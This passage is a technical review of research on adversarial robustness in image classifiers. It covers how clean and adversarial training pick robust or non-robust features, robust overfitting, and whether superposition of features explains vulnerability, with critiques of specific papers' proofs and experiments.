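Yuanzhi Li, who wrote *Feature Purification* with Allen-Zhu, later worked with Binghui Li on a model in which every image has both a robust and a non-robust feature. The sparse coding and cluster models have no separate non-robust feature that a network could use instead of its robust ones. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (ICLR 2025), Li and Li proved that a network mainly learns the non-robust feature in clean training and the robust one in adversarial training.

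### Strong features in few patches, weak features in many

An input consists of P patches, each a list of d numbers, like the small squares of a photograph. Each class has a robust feature vector u and a non-robust one v. All these vectors have length 1 and lie along different coordinate axes. Every patch contains one of its class's two features, plus noise ξ:

- Robust patch: x_p = α·u + ξ_p
- Non-robust patch: x_p = β·v + ξ_p

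The attacker may change each number by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit). The robust feature u is stronger than this limit and the non-robust feature v is weaker (α > ε > β). The attacker can therefore replace v in a patch with another class's non-robust feature, but can only weaken u.

The second assumption is that the non-robust feature, v, is denser than the robust feature, u. This means that the sum of the cubed feature strengths across all patches is larger for v than for u. Li and Li have in mind photographs where a cat's ears fill a few patches and faint texture appears in most of the others.

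The network is convolutional, which means that it applies the same neurons to every patch. Its score for class i is

F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p σ(⟨w_{i,r}, x_p⟩)

where r runs over the neurons for that class and p over the patches. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The activation σ is a smoothed ReLU. It is zero for negative values, grows like a cube for small positive ones and becomes a straight line for larger ones. During training, each weight vector has approximately the form

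w ≈ A·u + B·v

where u and v belong to the neuron's own class. A and B start out random and tiny, and the question is which of them grows.

### Why clean training learns the weak feature

When the network sees an image, gradient descent changes a neuron of the correct class by an amount proportional to

s · Σ_p σ′(⟨w, x_p⟩) · x_p

Here s is 1 minus the probability that the network gives the correct class, and σ′ is the slope of the activation. On a robust patch without noise, the neuron's value is αA. A cubic activation has a slope proportional to (αA)² there, and the patch itself is α·u. The patch therefore adds α³A² to A, and a non-robust patch adds β³B² to B in the same way. Over the whole image,

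- A grows in proportion to s · A² · Σα³
- B grows in proportion to s · B² · Σβ³

Li and Li's simulation used one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The cubed strengths sum to 2³ = 8 for the robust feature u and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust feature v, so B, the network's learned weight on v, grows faster.

Because the growth rates contain A² and B², a small advantage becomes a large one. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own square rises slowly at first and then shoots up. If A and B start at the same value, A has only about doubled by the time B shoots up. The network then classifies the training images confidently, so s falls towards zero and A stops growing too. The two features compete only through this shared factor. By the end, the largest B is of order log d, while the largest A is still close to its starting size of roughly 1/√d.

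Theorem 4.3 covers clean training from random weights when d is large. With high probability, the trained network classifies almost all new images correctly, including images with u removed but v intact. Its robust accuracy is close to zero. The attack in the proof replaces v with another class's non-robust feature in every non-robust patch. This perturbation doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it would also fool other networks trained on the same data.

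The outcome depends on the density assumption, as a few variations on the simulation's numbers show:

| Strength of the robust patch | Activation for small values | Total for u | Total for v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linear | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | Cubic | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | Fourth power | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | Cubic | 27 | 15 |

With a robust strength of 3, clean training would learn the robust feature first unless there were at least 28 non-robust patches. If the robust feature were ten times as strong as the non-robust one, reversing the order would take more than a thousand non-robust patches for every robust patch. Higher powers also favor strong features, which recalls Min and Vidal's finding that networks with higher powers in their neurons are more robust. The assumption that non-robust patches are dense is plausible for texture, but Li and Li do not measure the strength or number of such patches in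 real photographs.

### The two phases of adversarial training

Li and Li train adversarially with an attack that takes one step along the gradient to lower the score of the correct class. In a non-robust patch, this gradient is proportional to the sum of β²B³ over the neurons. The attack therefore has almost no effect while B is small, and the first phase resembles clean training, in which the network learns v faster.

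The attack gets stronger as B grows. In the simulation, its step size is 1,000. If a single neuron dominates, the attack removes 1,000 × B³ from each non-robust patch of strength 1, so it erases v once B reaches 0.1. The attacked images then no longer contain v, so training on them can't increase B.

At that point, the fifteen non-robust patches of an unmodified image add only 15 × 0.1³/3 = 0.005 to the correct class's score. This is enough to classify the image correctly, but only by a small margin, so s remains large. In clean training, v kept u small by driving s towards zero. Here v stalls too early to do that, so u keeps growing.

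A full-strength attack reduces the robust feature from 2 to 0.8, 40% of its original strength, so its total falls from 8 to 8 × 0.4³ ≈ 0.5. Growth is about sixteen times slower than in clean training, but the total for v is zero, so A overtakes B in the second phase.

The simulation had two classes, 100 training images and 100 neurons for each class. In clean training, the non-robust feature v dominated throughout. In adversarial training, the phase change came near step 150. Before then, the network classified every unmodified test image correctly and none of the attacked ones. Afterwards, it almost stopped learning v, while its learning of the robust feature u and its robust accuracy began to increase.

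Theorem 4.4 generalizes this to large d. Adversarial training from random weights ends with a network that recognizes almost all images by their robust features alone. This network also classifies almost all new images correctly under every perturbation within the limit.

### An attack that the proof leaves out

The last part of the theorem conflicts with the density assumption. An attacker can also add another class's *robust* feature, at strength ε, to every patch. If the network has learned only robust features and its neurons are in their linear range, then in the simulation's setting the correct class's score is proportional to 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the wrong class's score to 16 × 1.2 = 19.2. The proof in the appendix omits this contribution from its bound on the wrong class's score.

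No classifier could be fully robust in that setting. Leaving noise aside, two images from different classes differ by at most 2 in any coordinate, so the image halfway between them differs from each by at most 1. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 1.2 can therefore turn either image into the halfway image. The robust accuracy in the simulation measures accuracy against PGD, not against the worst attack. PGD may miss such perturbations because a cubic neuron has almost no gradient when its value is close to zero.

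Choosing different numbers does not resolve the conflict. To withstand the added features, a network of this kind must have fewer than α/ε total patches per robust patch. The density assumption requires more than (α/β)³ non-robust patches per robust patch, which is larger because ε is greater than β. The growth rates do not depend on this part of the proof, since the training attack only weakens the features of the correct class. The model therefore supports the claim that adversarial training changes which features dominate, but not that it produces full robustness.

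### Tests on digits and photographs

In real images nobody knows u and v, so Li and Li rebuilt test images from the activations of a clean or a robust network, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. The first set should contain mainly non-robust features of the correct class, and the second mainly robust ones. They then measured how well other networks classified each set. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the others:

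| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust features | Accuracy on robust features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN, clean | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
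| SVHN, adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

All the changes go in the direction the model predicts, but their sizes only partly fit it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers accuracy on non-robust features by 81 points, almost to the 10% expected from guessing, but raises accuracy on robust features by less than 7 points. In the model, clean training hardly learns the robust feature, whereas the cleanly trained CIFAR-10 network already recognizes 61% of the images that contain mainly robust features. Some of that 61% may come from non-robust features that remained in the rebuilt images, as Crawford and colleagues' results suggest. If most of it comes from robust features, adversarial training on photographs removes non-robust features without having to learn many robust ones. The loss of non-robust features would fit replacement, but the small gain in robust ones would fit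 Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that clean training already finds most of the robust features.

Li and Li also tried to show that adversarial examples come from non-robust features. They perturbed pictures of one class so that a reference network's activations on them approached its activations on a random picture from another class. When they perturbed dogs toward cats, the attack fooled a separately trained clean network 80.4% of the time with a clean reference network and 9.6% of the time with a robust one. Against an adversarially trained network, the rates were 15.2% with the clean reference network and 26.0% with the robust one.

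The first comparison is less informative than it looks because adversarial training makes a network's activations hard to move within the limit, so an attack that relies on those activations starts at a disadvantage. Perturbations should also transfer between clean networks if they all contain the same dense mixture.

### Why the same training does not purify here

In this model, the neurons responsible for the network's answers point mainly along v after clean training and mainly along u, which is at right angles to v, after adversarial training. In the sparse coding example, adversarial training turned a neuron by only about 8 degrees.

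Most of this difference comes from the data. In the sparse coding model, no dictionary vector is a fragile substitute for another, and the network barely relies on the dense mixture. In the patch model, v is a complete substitute for u. The network can get nearly all its clean accuracy from v, and after that, training no longer pushes it to learn u.

Another difference is that Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem starts from a cleanly trained network, which already has the right main features, while Li and Li's starts from random weights. But starting the patch model from a cleanly trained network would probably not make it a case of purification. Clean training leaves A close to its tiny initial value, so the robust feature would still have to grow from almost nothing.

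This model of replacement does not explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In the model, every image contains a robust feature that identifies its class, so a network can give up v without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by more than 9 points. To reproduce that drop, the model would need some images with a weak or missing robust feature.

Elimadi uses a similar split in a small model with limited storage, and also attributes the disappearance of non-robust features to the extra loss an attacker can cause through them.

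### When the attack almost erases the robust feature

The robust feature outgrows the non-robust one because enough of it survives the attack. With a cubic activation, an attack that removes 60% of a feature's strength leaves 6.4% of its growth rate, but one that removes 95% leaves only about 0.01%. Li and Li had studied such an attack in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023).

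In Li and Li's model, one patch of each input contains a meaningful feature, and the others contain only random noise. The attacker may change only the meaningful feature but can remove nearly all of it. At first the network learns this feature well enough to classify unmodified inputs. But attacked inputs contain almost none of the feature, so the network lowers the remaining loss by memorizing the noise in each training input. New inputs contain different noise, so the memorized patterns don't help classify them.

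This network correctly classifies almost all attacked training inputs and almost all unmodified new inputs, but it misclassifies at least about half of the attacked new inputs (Theorem 5.9). In a small simulation with 20 training inputs, robust accuracy was 100% on the training data and 17.5% on new data, while clean accuracy on new data was 98.5%.

Real networks show a milder form of this problem, called robust overfitting. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. This decline does not occur in the setting of Theorem 4.4, because the network eventually learns the robust feature and keeps it.

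### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer a different explanation of robust overfitting, based on which robust features a network keeps. They distinguish class-specific features from cross-class features, such as the wheels that cars and trucks share. They argue that during adversarial training a network first learns both kinds and later abandons the cross-class ones.

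Li and Li's measurement uses the network's last layer, where the score for class i is a sum of terms g_j(x) · W_ij. Here g_j(x) is the activation of feature j and W_ij is its weight for that class. Averaging each term over the attacked test images of class i gives an attribution vector for the class. The cosine between two classes' vectors shows how far the network relies on the same features for both. They call the sum of the positive cosines over all ordered pairs of different classes the class attribution similarity (CAS). Ten classes make 90 such pairs, so the highest possible CAS is 90.

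They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108. They also tried larger limits:

| Stage of training | CAS, limit 8/255 | CAS, limit 12/255 | CAS, limit 16/255 | Robust accuracy, limit 8/255 | Robust accuracy, limit 12/255 | Robust accuracy, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 36.9% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
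| Most robust epoch | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Last epoch | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

With a limit of 8/255, the average positive overlap between two classes falls from about 0.28 at the peak to 0.10 at the end. Wei and colleagues found similar declines on two other datasets, with an ℓ2 limit and with a transformer, a different type of network. With a limit of 2/255, there was little robust overfitting and CAS changed little.

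In their explanation, an ordinary label marks a picture only as a car, but a wheel detector also raises the score for "truck". While the loss is large, wheels help because they separate cars and trucks from the other eight classes. Once the loss is small, the raised truck score makes the loss harder to reduce further, and the network shifts its weight to features that only cars have. In one example, the most robust network relied on the whole car, including its wheels, while the final one relied only on the roof and misclassified the attacked picture.

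They illustrate the cost of shared features with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. When present, a feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best weights under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε are

w_own = (μ − 2ε)/λ

w_shared = (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ

or zero where the formula is negative. The constant λ penalizes large weights. The extra term σ/√π arises because the loss compares the correct class with the *highest* wrong score. Each wrong class benefits from one of the shared features, and the larger of two noisy values is on average σ/√π above their mean.

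With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, training sets the shared weight to zero. Under attack, the correct class then beats a given wrong class 66% of the time, compared with 71% if both kinds of feature had equal weights. Minimizing this loss therefore discards features that would have improved robust accuracy.

However, this calculation doesn't describe overfitting. It averages over all possible data, so training and test images don't differ, and it compares attack sizes rather than early and late epochs. The evidence for forgetting over time is the decline in CAS, which is only correlational. At 8/255, CAS is lower at the last epoch than at epoch 10, yet robust accuracy is higher, so CAS alone can't determine robustness. The researchers also cut the learning rate at epoch 100, shortly before the peak, and this cut could have affected both CAS and robust accuracy.

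Wei and colleagues also use their account to explain why softer labels help. In distillation, a teacher network might label a picture 80% car and 15% truck, so the new network is penalized less for using wheels. With such labels, CAS and robust accuracy hardly fell after the peak.

Soft labels do not always prevent the decline. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace it to particular training images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods with ten random seeds each. At their most robust epochs, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack. For a larger architecture, the number was 1,559, so these images are not simply mislabelled.

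Li and Li argue that a network that can't represent the robust features of such images memorizes their noise instead. In their version of the patch model, a few such images are enough to raise robust test error from near zero to at least about one half, even though the network has learned the robust feature of the other images. When they replaced up to 20% of a CIFAR-10 training set with such images, robust overfitting got worse.

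A teacher can prevent this if it is uncertain about the difficult images. Across five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell after its peak by an average of 0.53 points with an uncertain teacher and 7.23 points with a confident one. A confident teacher's labels are almost as hard as ordinary ones, so the result is compatible with the cross-class account. But it suggests soft labels matter most on images the network can't otherwise learn. Neither team tested whether preserving shared features alone would stop the decline.

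Both explanations imply that a network's features keep changing after its robustness peaks. Allen-Zhu and Li's cosine test ended too early to cover this period.

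## Networks that store more features than they have dimensions

In all the models so far, the network has enough dimensions to keep its features separate. Allen-Zhu and Li's dictionary, for example, has exactly as many vectors as the input has dimensions. Real networks often have fewer dimensions than features. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 holds 512 numbers, and a version trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from them. Superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, could make such a network vulnerable even if the data contained no brittle features and training added no contamination.

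### How overlapping features interfere

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activations. Suppose there are M features with directions v₁, …, v_M, each of length 1, and the input contains them in amounts a₁, …, a_M. The activations are then

h = a₁v₁ + … + a_M v_M

To find out how much of feature j is present, the next layer can project h onto vⱼ:

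⟨vⱼ, h⟩ = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩

The first term is the right answer. The sum is interference, the error caused by the other features that overlap with feature j. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to each other, so if M is larger than d, some of these overlaps can't be zero.

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least about 0.2. If an ordinary input contains five features other than feature j in amounts of 0.5, their contributions to feature j's readout partly cancel, and the interference is typically about 0.2. A threshold can remove an error of that size. But an attacker can nudge all 99 other features by just 0.05 each, up or down according to the sign of their overlap with feature j, so that every nudge raises the readout. Together they raise it by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1, as if feature j were fully present. The perturbation has an ℓ2 length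 of only 0.5. Random nudges of the same size would typically shift the readout by 0.1.

The best attack also changes feature j directly. If the overlaps are spread evenly, it moves the readout √(M/d) times as far as it could without superposition, or about 2.2 times in this example.

### Toy models of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in small networks. They trained each network to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

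x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so the entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between directions. The number of features the network stores depends on sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Two features with opposite directions can share a dimension with little interference, because when one is present, the other's readout is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

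Without superposition, the first row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), but with superposition it looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and an attacker can use all the small entries at once. When attacked with perturbations 10% as long as the average input, models became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More training data would not help, because superposition is the best solution for sparse data.

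Elhage and colleagues also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks' length was 80% of the input's. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis extended the idea in August 2025. They trained 30 networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, from 100% of inputs down to 10%. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip at the point where features pair up in opposite directions. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so the experiment can't completely isolate the effect of superposition. They argue that sparser data should by itself make a network less vulnerable, because with fewer active features an attacker finds fewer ReLUs switched on.

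Their second experiment avoids the problem by keeping the data fixed and changing the training. When half of the training loss came from attacked inputs, the networks stored fewer features per dimension at the same sparsity and became less vulnerable. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, the average overlap between different features was about twice as high after clean training as after adversarial training. They argue that clean training keeps average interference low, while adversarial training has to keep worst-case interference low.

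However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than one would expect from the number of features they store per dimension, so robustness probably also depends on which features overlap.

### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi used the same kind of network in August 2026 to study how adversarial training reduces superposition. In a first experiment with 100 equally strong features, the adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the cleanly trained ones at all four sparsity levels tested, which ranged from 78% to 90%. Elimadi chose this range because it shows the effect, so finding the effect at all four levels is not evidence in itself.

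The second experiment used Li and Li's split between a few strong robust features and many weak non-robust ones. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while the cleanly trained network dropped none at 88% and 90% sparsity. Elimadi therefore attributes the fall in superposition to the loss of non-robust features.

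The strengths make this outcome hard to avoid. In the code that generates the data, a feature that is present at 90% sparsity has a value between 0.9 and 1 before scaling. A typical input contains about three strong features and seven weak ones, and the attack has 10% of the average input's length:

| | Approximate ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| All strong features in a typical input | 9.9 |
| The attack | 1.0 |
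| All weak features in a typical input | 0.5 |
| One weak feature | 0.19 |

An attacker can erase every weak feature in the input with half of the permitted perturbation, or change a single one by five times its size. At the other sparsity levels, the attack is still about twice the size of all the weak features together and up to nearly eight times the size of a single one. A network gains little from storing features that an attacker can overwrite completely, so the experiment mostly confirms that adversarial training drops features much smaller than the attack. A better test would use features with a range of strengths around the size of the attack.

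The networks also rebuild their inputs rather than predict labels, so the weak features are non-robust in the sense of being small, but they are not "useful" in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi's explanation does not fit the first experiment well. All the features there were equally strong, so none was less robust than the others, yet adversarial training still dropped some. Interference is a more likely reason in that case.

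Elimadi reports that the dropped features interfere more with other features than the kept ones do, but the formula uses WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units. The overlaps between features are in WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. This may be a misprint, since the text describes comparing the columns of W, which do represent features. Even with the correct formula, there may be a problem, because Elimadi counts a feature as dropped when its column is shorter than 0.01 and normalizes W before calculating the overlaps. If this scales every column to length 1, the leftover noise in a dropped feature's column is treated as a full direction, and the result is a poor measure of how much the feature would have interfered if the network had kept it.

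### Whether attacks follow the overlaps

If attackers exploit interference, the overlaps should predict which perturbations work. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input with a matrix W_e and then scores each class c with a vector w_c. Because the correct label is easy to recompute, they could require a successful attack to change the network's answer without changing the correct one.

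To move an input from class s towards class t, the best perturbation of a given ℓ2 length is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

This perturbation changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, including classes unrelated to s or t. The perturbations PGD found closely matched the formula. Their average cosine with the predicted direction was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions had a cosine of about zero.

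The match is less informative than it looks. In any linear network, with or without superposition, the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients. The better evidence comes from varying the number of classes per dimension. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Robust accuracy fell as the layer became more crowded:

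| Dimensions of the layer | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't explain the pattern, although adding classes could also make the task harder in other ways. The network with ten classes in five dimensions was far more robust (87.2%) than the one with six classes in two dimensions (31.0%).

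Stevinson and colleagues also attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to correlations in the data. Features that often occur together would interfere often, so training tends to arrange them to keep this interference small. Strong correlations therefore force separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement. One arrangement may be a rotated copy of the other, but rotation leaves the overlaps and the best attacks unchanged. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent, compared with 33% when they were correlated in pairs and 98% when the correlations linked all the classes in a ring. The arrangements differed in the first case and were almost identical in the last.

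For images, they trained transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared the perturbation's changes to the class scores with the changes predicted from the overlaps, excluding the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

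A similar effect appeared without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effective number of dimensions in the final activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations describe how an attack affects other classes, but they don't show that the overlaps make the network vulnerable. If two numbers determine all ten scores, the scores have to move together whatever causes the mistake. The accuracies suggest that crowding in the last layer is not the main cause. At an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, the CIFAR-10 transformers performed as follows:

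| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The attack reversed 80% of the correct answers in the most crowded network and 85% in the one with a dimension for every class. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability doesn't come from a loss of capacity. By the same figures, relieving the crowding in this layer did almost nothing for robustness, though superposition in earlier layers could still contribute to vulnerability. They call superposition a "sufficient (though not necessary)" condition for adversarial vulnerability, and their results on the artificial task support that claim.

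### Looking for superposition with sparse autoencoders

In the hidden layers of real networks, nobody knows the true features, so nobody can count them directly. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. It converts each list of activations h into a longer list z that consists mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds h as

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

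The vectors dᵢ form a learned dictionary, and researchers treat each one as a candidate feature. Training minimizes the reconstruction error and keeps z sparse, either by penalizing the sum of its entries or by allowing only a fixed number of them to be nonzero.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained with ℓ2 perturbation limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, whether they were allowed 8, 16 or 32 active features. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because activations should be harder to reconstruct when their features are more numerous and overlap more. They could think of no other change in a network that would have the same effect.

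One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the activations simpler in a way unrelated to overlap. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two copies of the language model GPT-2 Small on the same text, one with clean training and one with adversarial training. The autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained copy. The gap was about 12% when all activations were scaled to the same length, so smaller activations alone do not explain it.

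But a measure that doesn't use autoencoders also changed. In the robust copy, the variance of the activations fell off faster from one principal direction to the next, and more so with stronger adversarial training. Elimadi takes this to confirm that the representation is simpler. It may also help explain the better reconstruction, because a dictionary of a given size can capture more of the variation when most of it lies along fewer directions, even if the features overlap as much as before. Gorton and Lewis standardized the activations of each network, which removes differences in scale but not in how the variance is spread across directions.

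They also found that attacked images activate more dictionary features than clean ones. In the last stage of ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 features on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. Interference would produce this increase, since the attacker nudges many features at once. But Allen-Zhu and Li had also found that rebuilding a perturbation takes many features, and they attributed this to dense mixtures. An autoencoder trained on clean images might also need more features for any activations it was not trained on.

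Other autoencoder measurements even point the other way. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted features by how evenly a network uses them. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

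By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition. In small networks, the number of effective features rose as much as twofold with two classes but fell by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers rose as much as fourfold. This gain disappeared when Bereska and colleagues reduced the network to a quarter of its width. They conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features where there is spare capacity and otherwise removes features.

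The two ResNet-18 results may be compatible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the same network has less spare capacity there than on CIFAR-10. The studies also measure different things, since F counts orthogonal and overlapping features alike. F also depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons. Still, if networks can become more robust while their number of effective features increases, adversarial training must be able to protect them without reducing the number of features they store.

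### Superposition and dense mixtures

*Feature Purification* proves that a network can be vulnerable without superposition. Allen-Zhu and Li preferred dictionary vectors at right angles because this rules out overlap between the features as the cause. They write that the dense mixture is "clearly NOT due to the correlation between features" and attribute it to gradient descent.

The two mechanisms also make a network fragile at different points. In the earlier example with a million dictionary vectors, a perturbation of length τ along the mixture changes a single neuron's value by only about 0.15τ, whereas one along the neuron's own dictionary vector changes it by τ. Each neuron is therefore nearly as reliable as a pure one, but the output is fragile because all 145 active neurons contain the same mixture and their small errors add up to 21τ. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, by contrast,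 even a single readout is 2.2 times as easy to move as it would be without overlap.

Adversarial training can remove a dense mixture and keep every feature. But 20 dimensions have room for only 20 features at right angles, so a network that stores 100 would have to drop 80 of them to eliminate the overlap. If those features help with classification, clean accuracy falls. Gorton and Lewis therefore expect an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. This would explain why real networks lose accuracy, which the purification theorem does not predict.

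Testing whether attacks transfer between networks could help distinguish the two accounts. In the sparse coding model, attacks transfer even though the features occur independently, because the data and the labels determine the mixture. In Stevinson and colleagues' model, attacks hardly transferred when the inputs were independent. But both accounts predict transfer for photographs, where features are correlated.

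The average overlap between neurons is less useful for this purpose. In the sparse coding example, any two contaminated neurons have a cosine of about 0.02, and adversarial training reduces it to almost zero. So when a network's true features are unknown, a fall in average overlap, like the one Gorton and Lewis found in their small networks, would fit either mechanism.

The pattern of the overlaps is more informative. Dense mixtures make neurons overlap along one shared direction, or perhaps a few in real networks, so removing those directions from the weights would eliminate nearly all of the overlap. If a layer instead stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, removing one direction would leave 100 features in 19 dimensions, and they would overlap slightly more.
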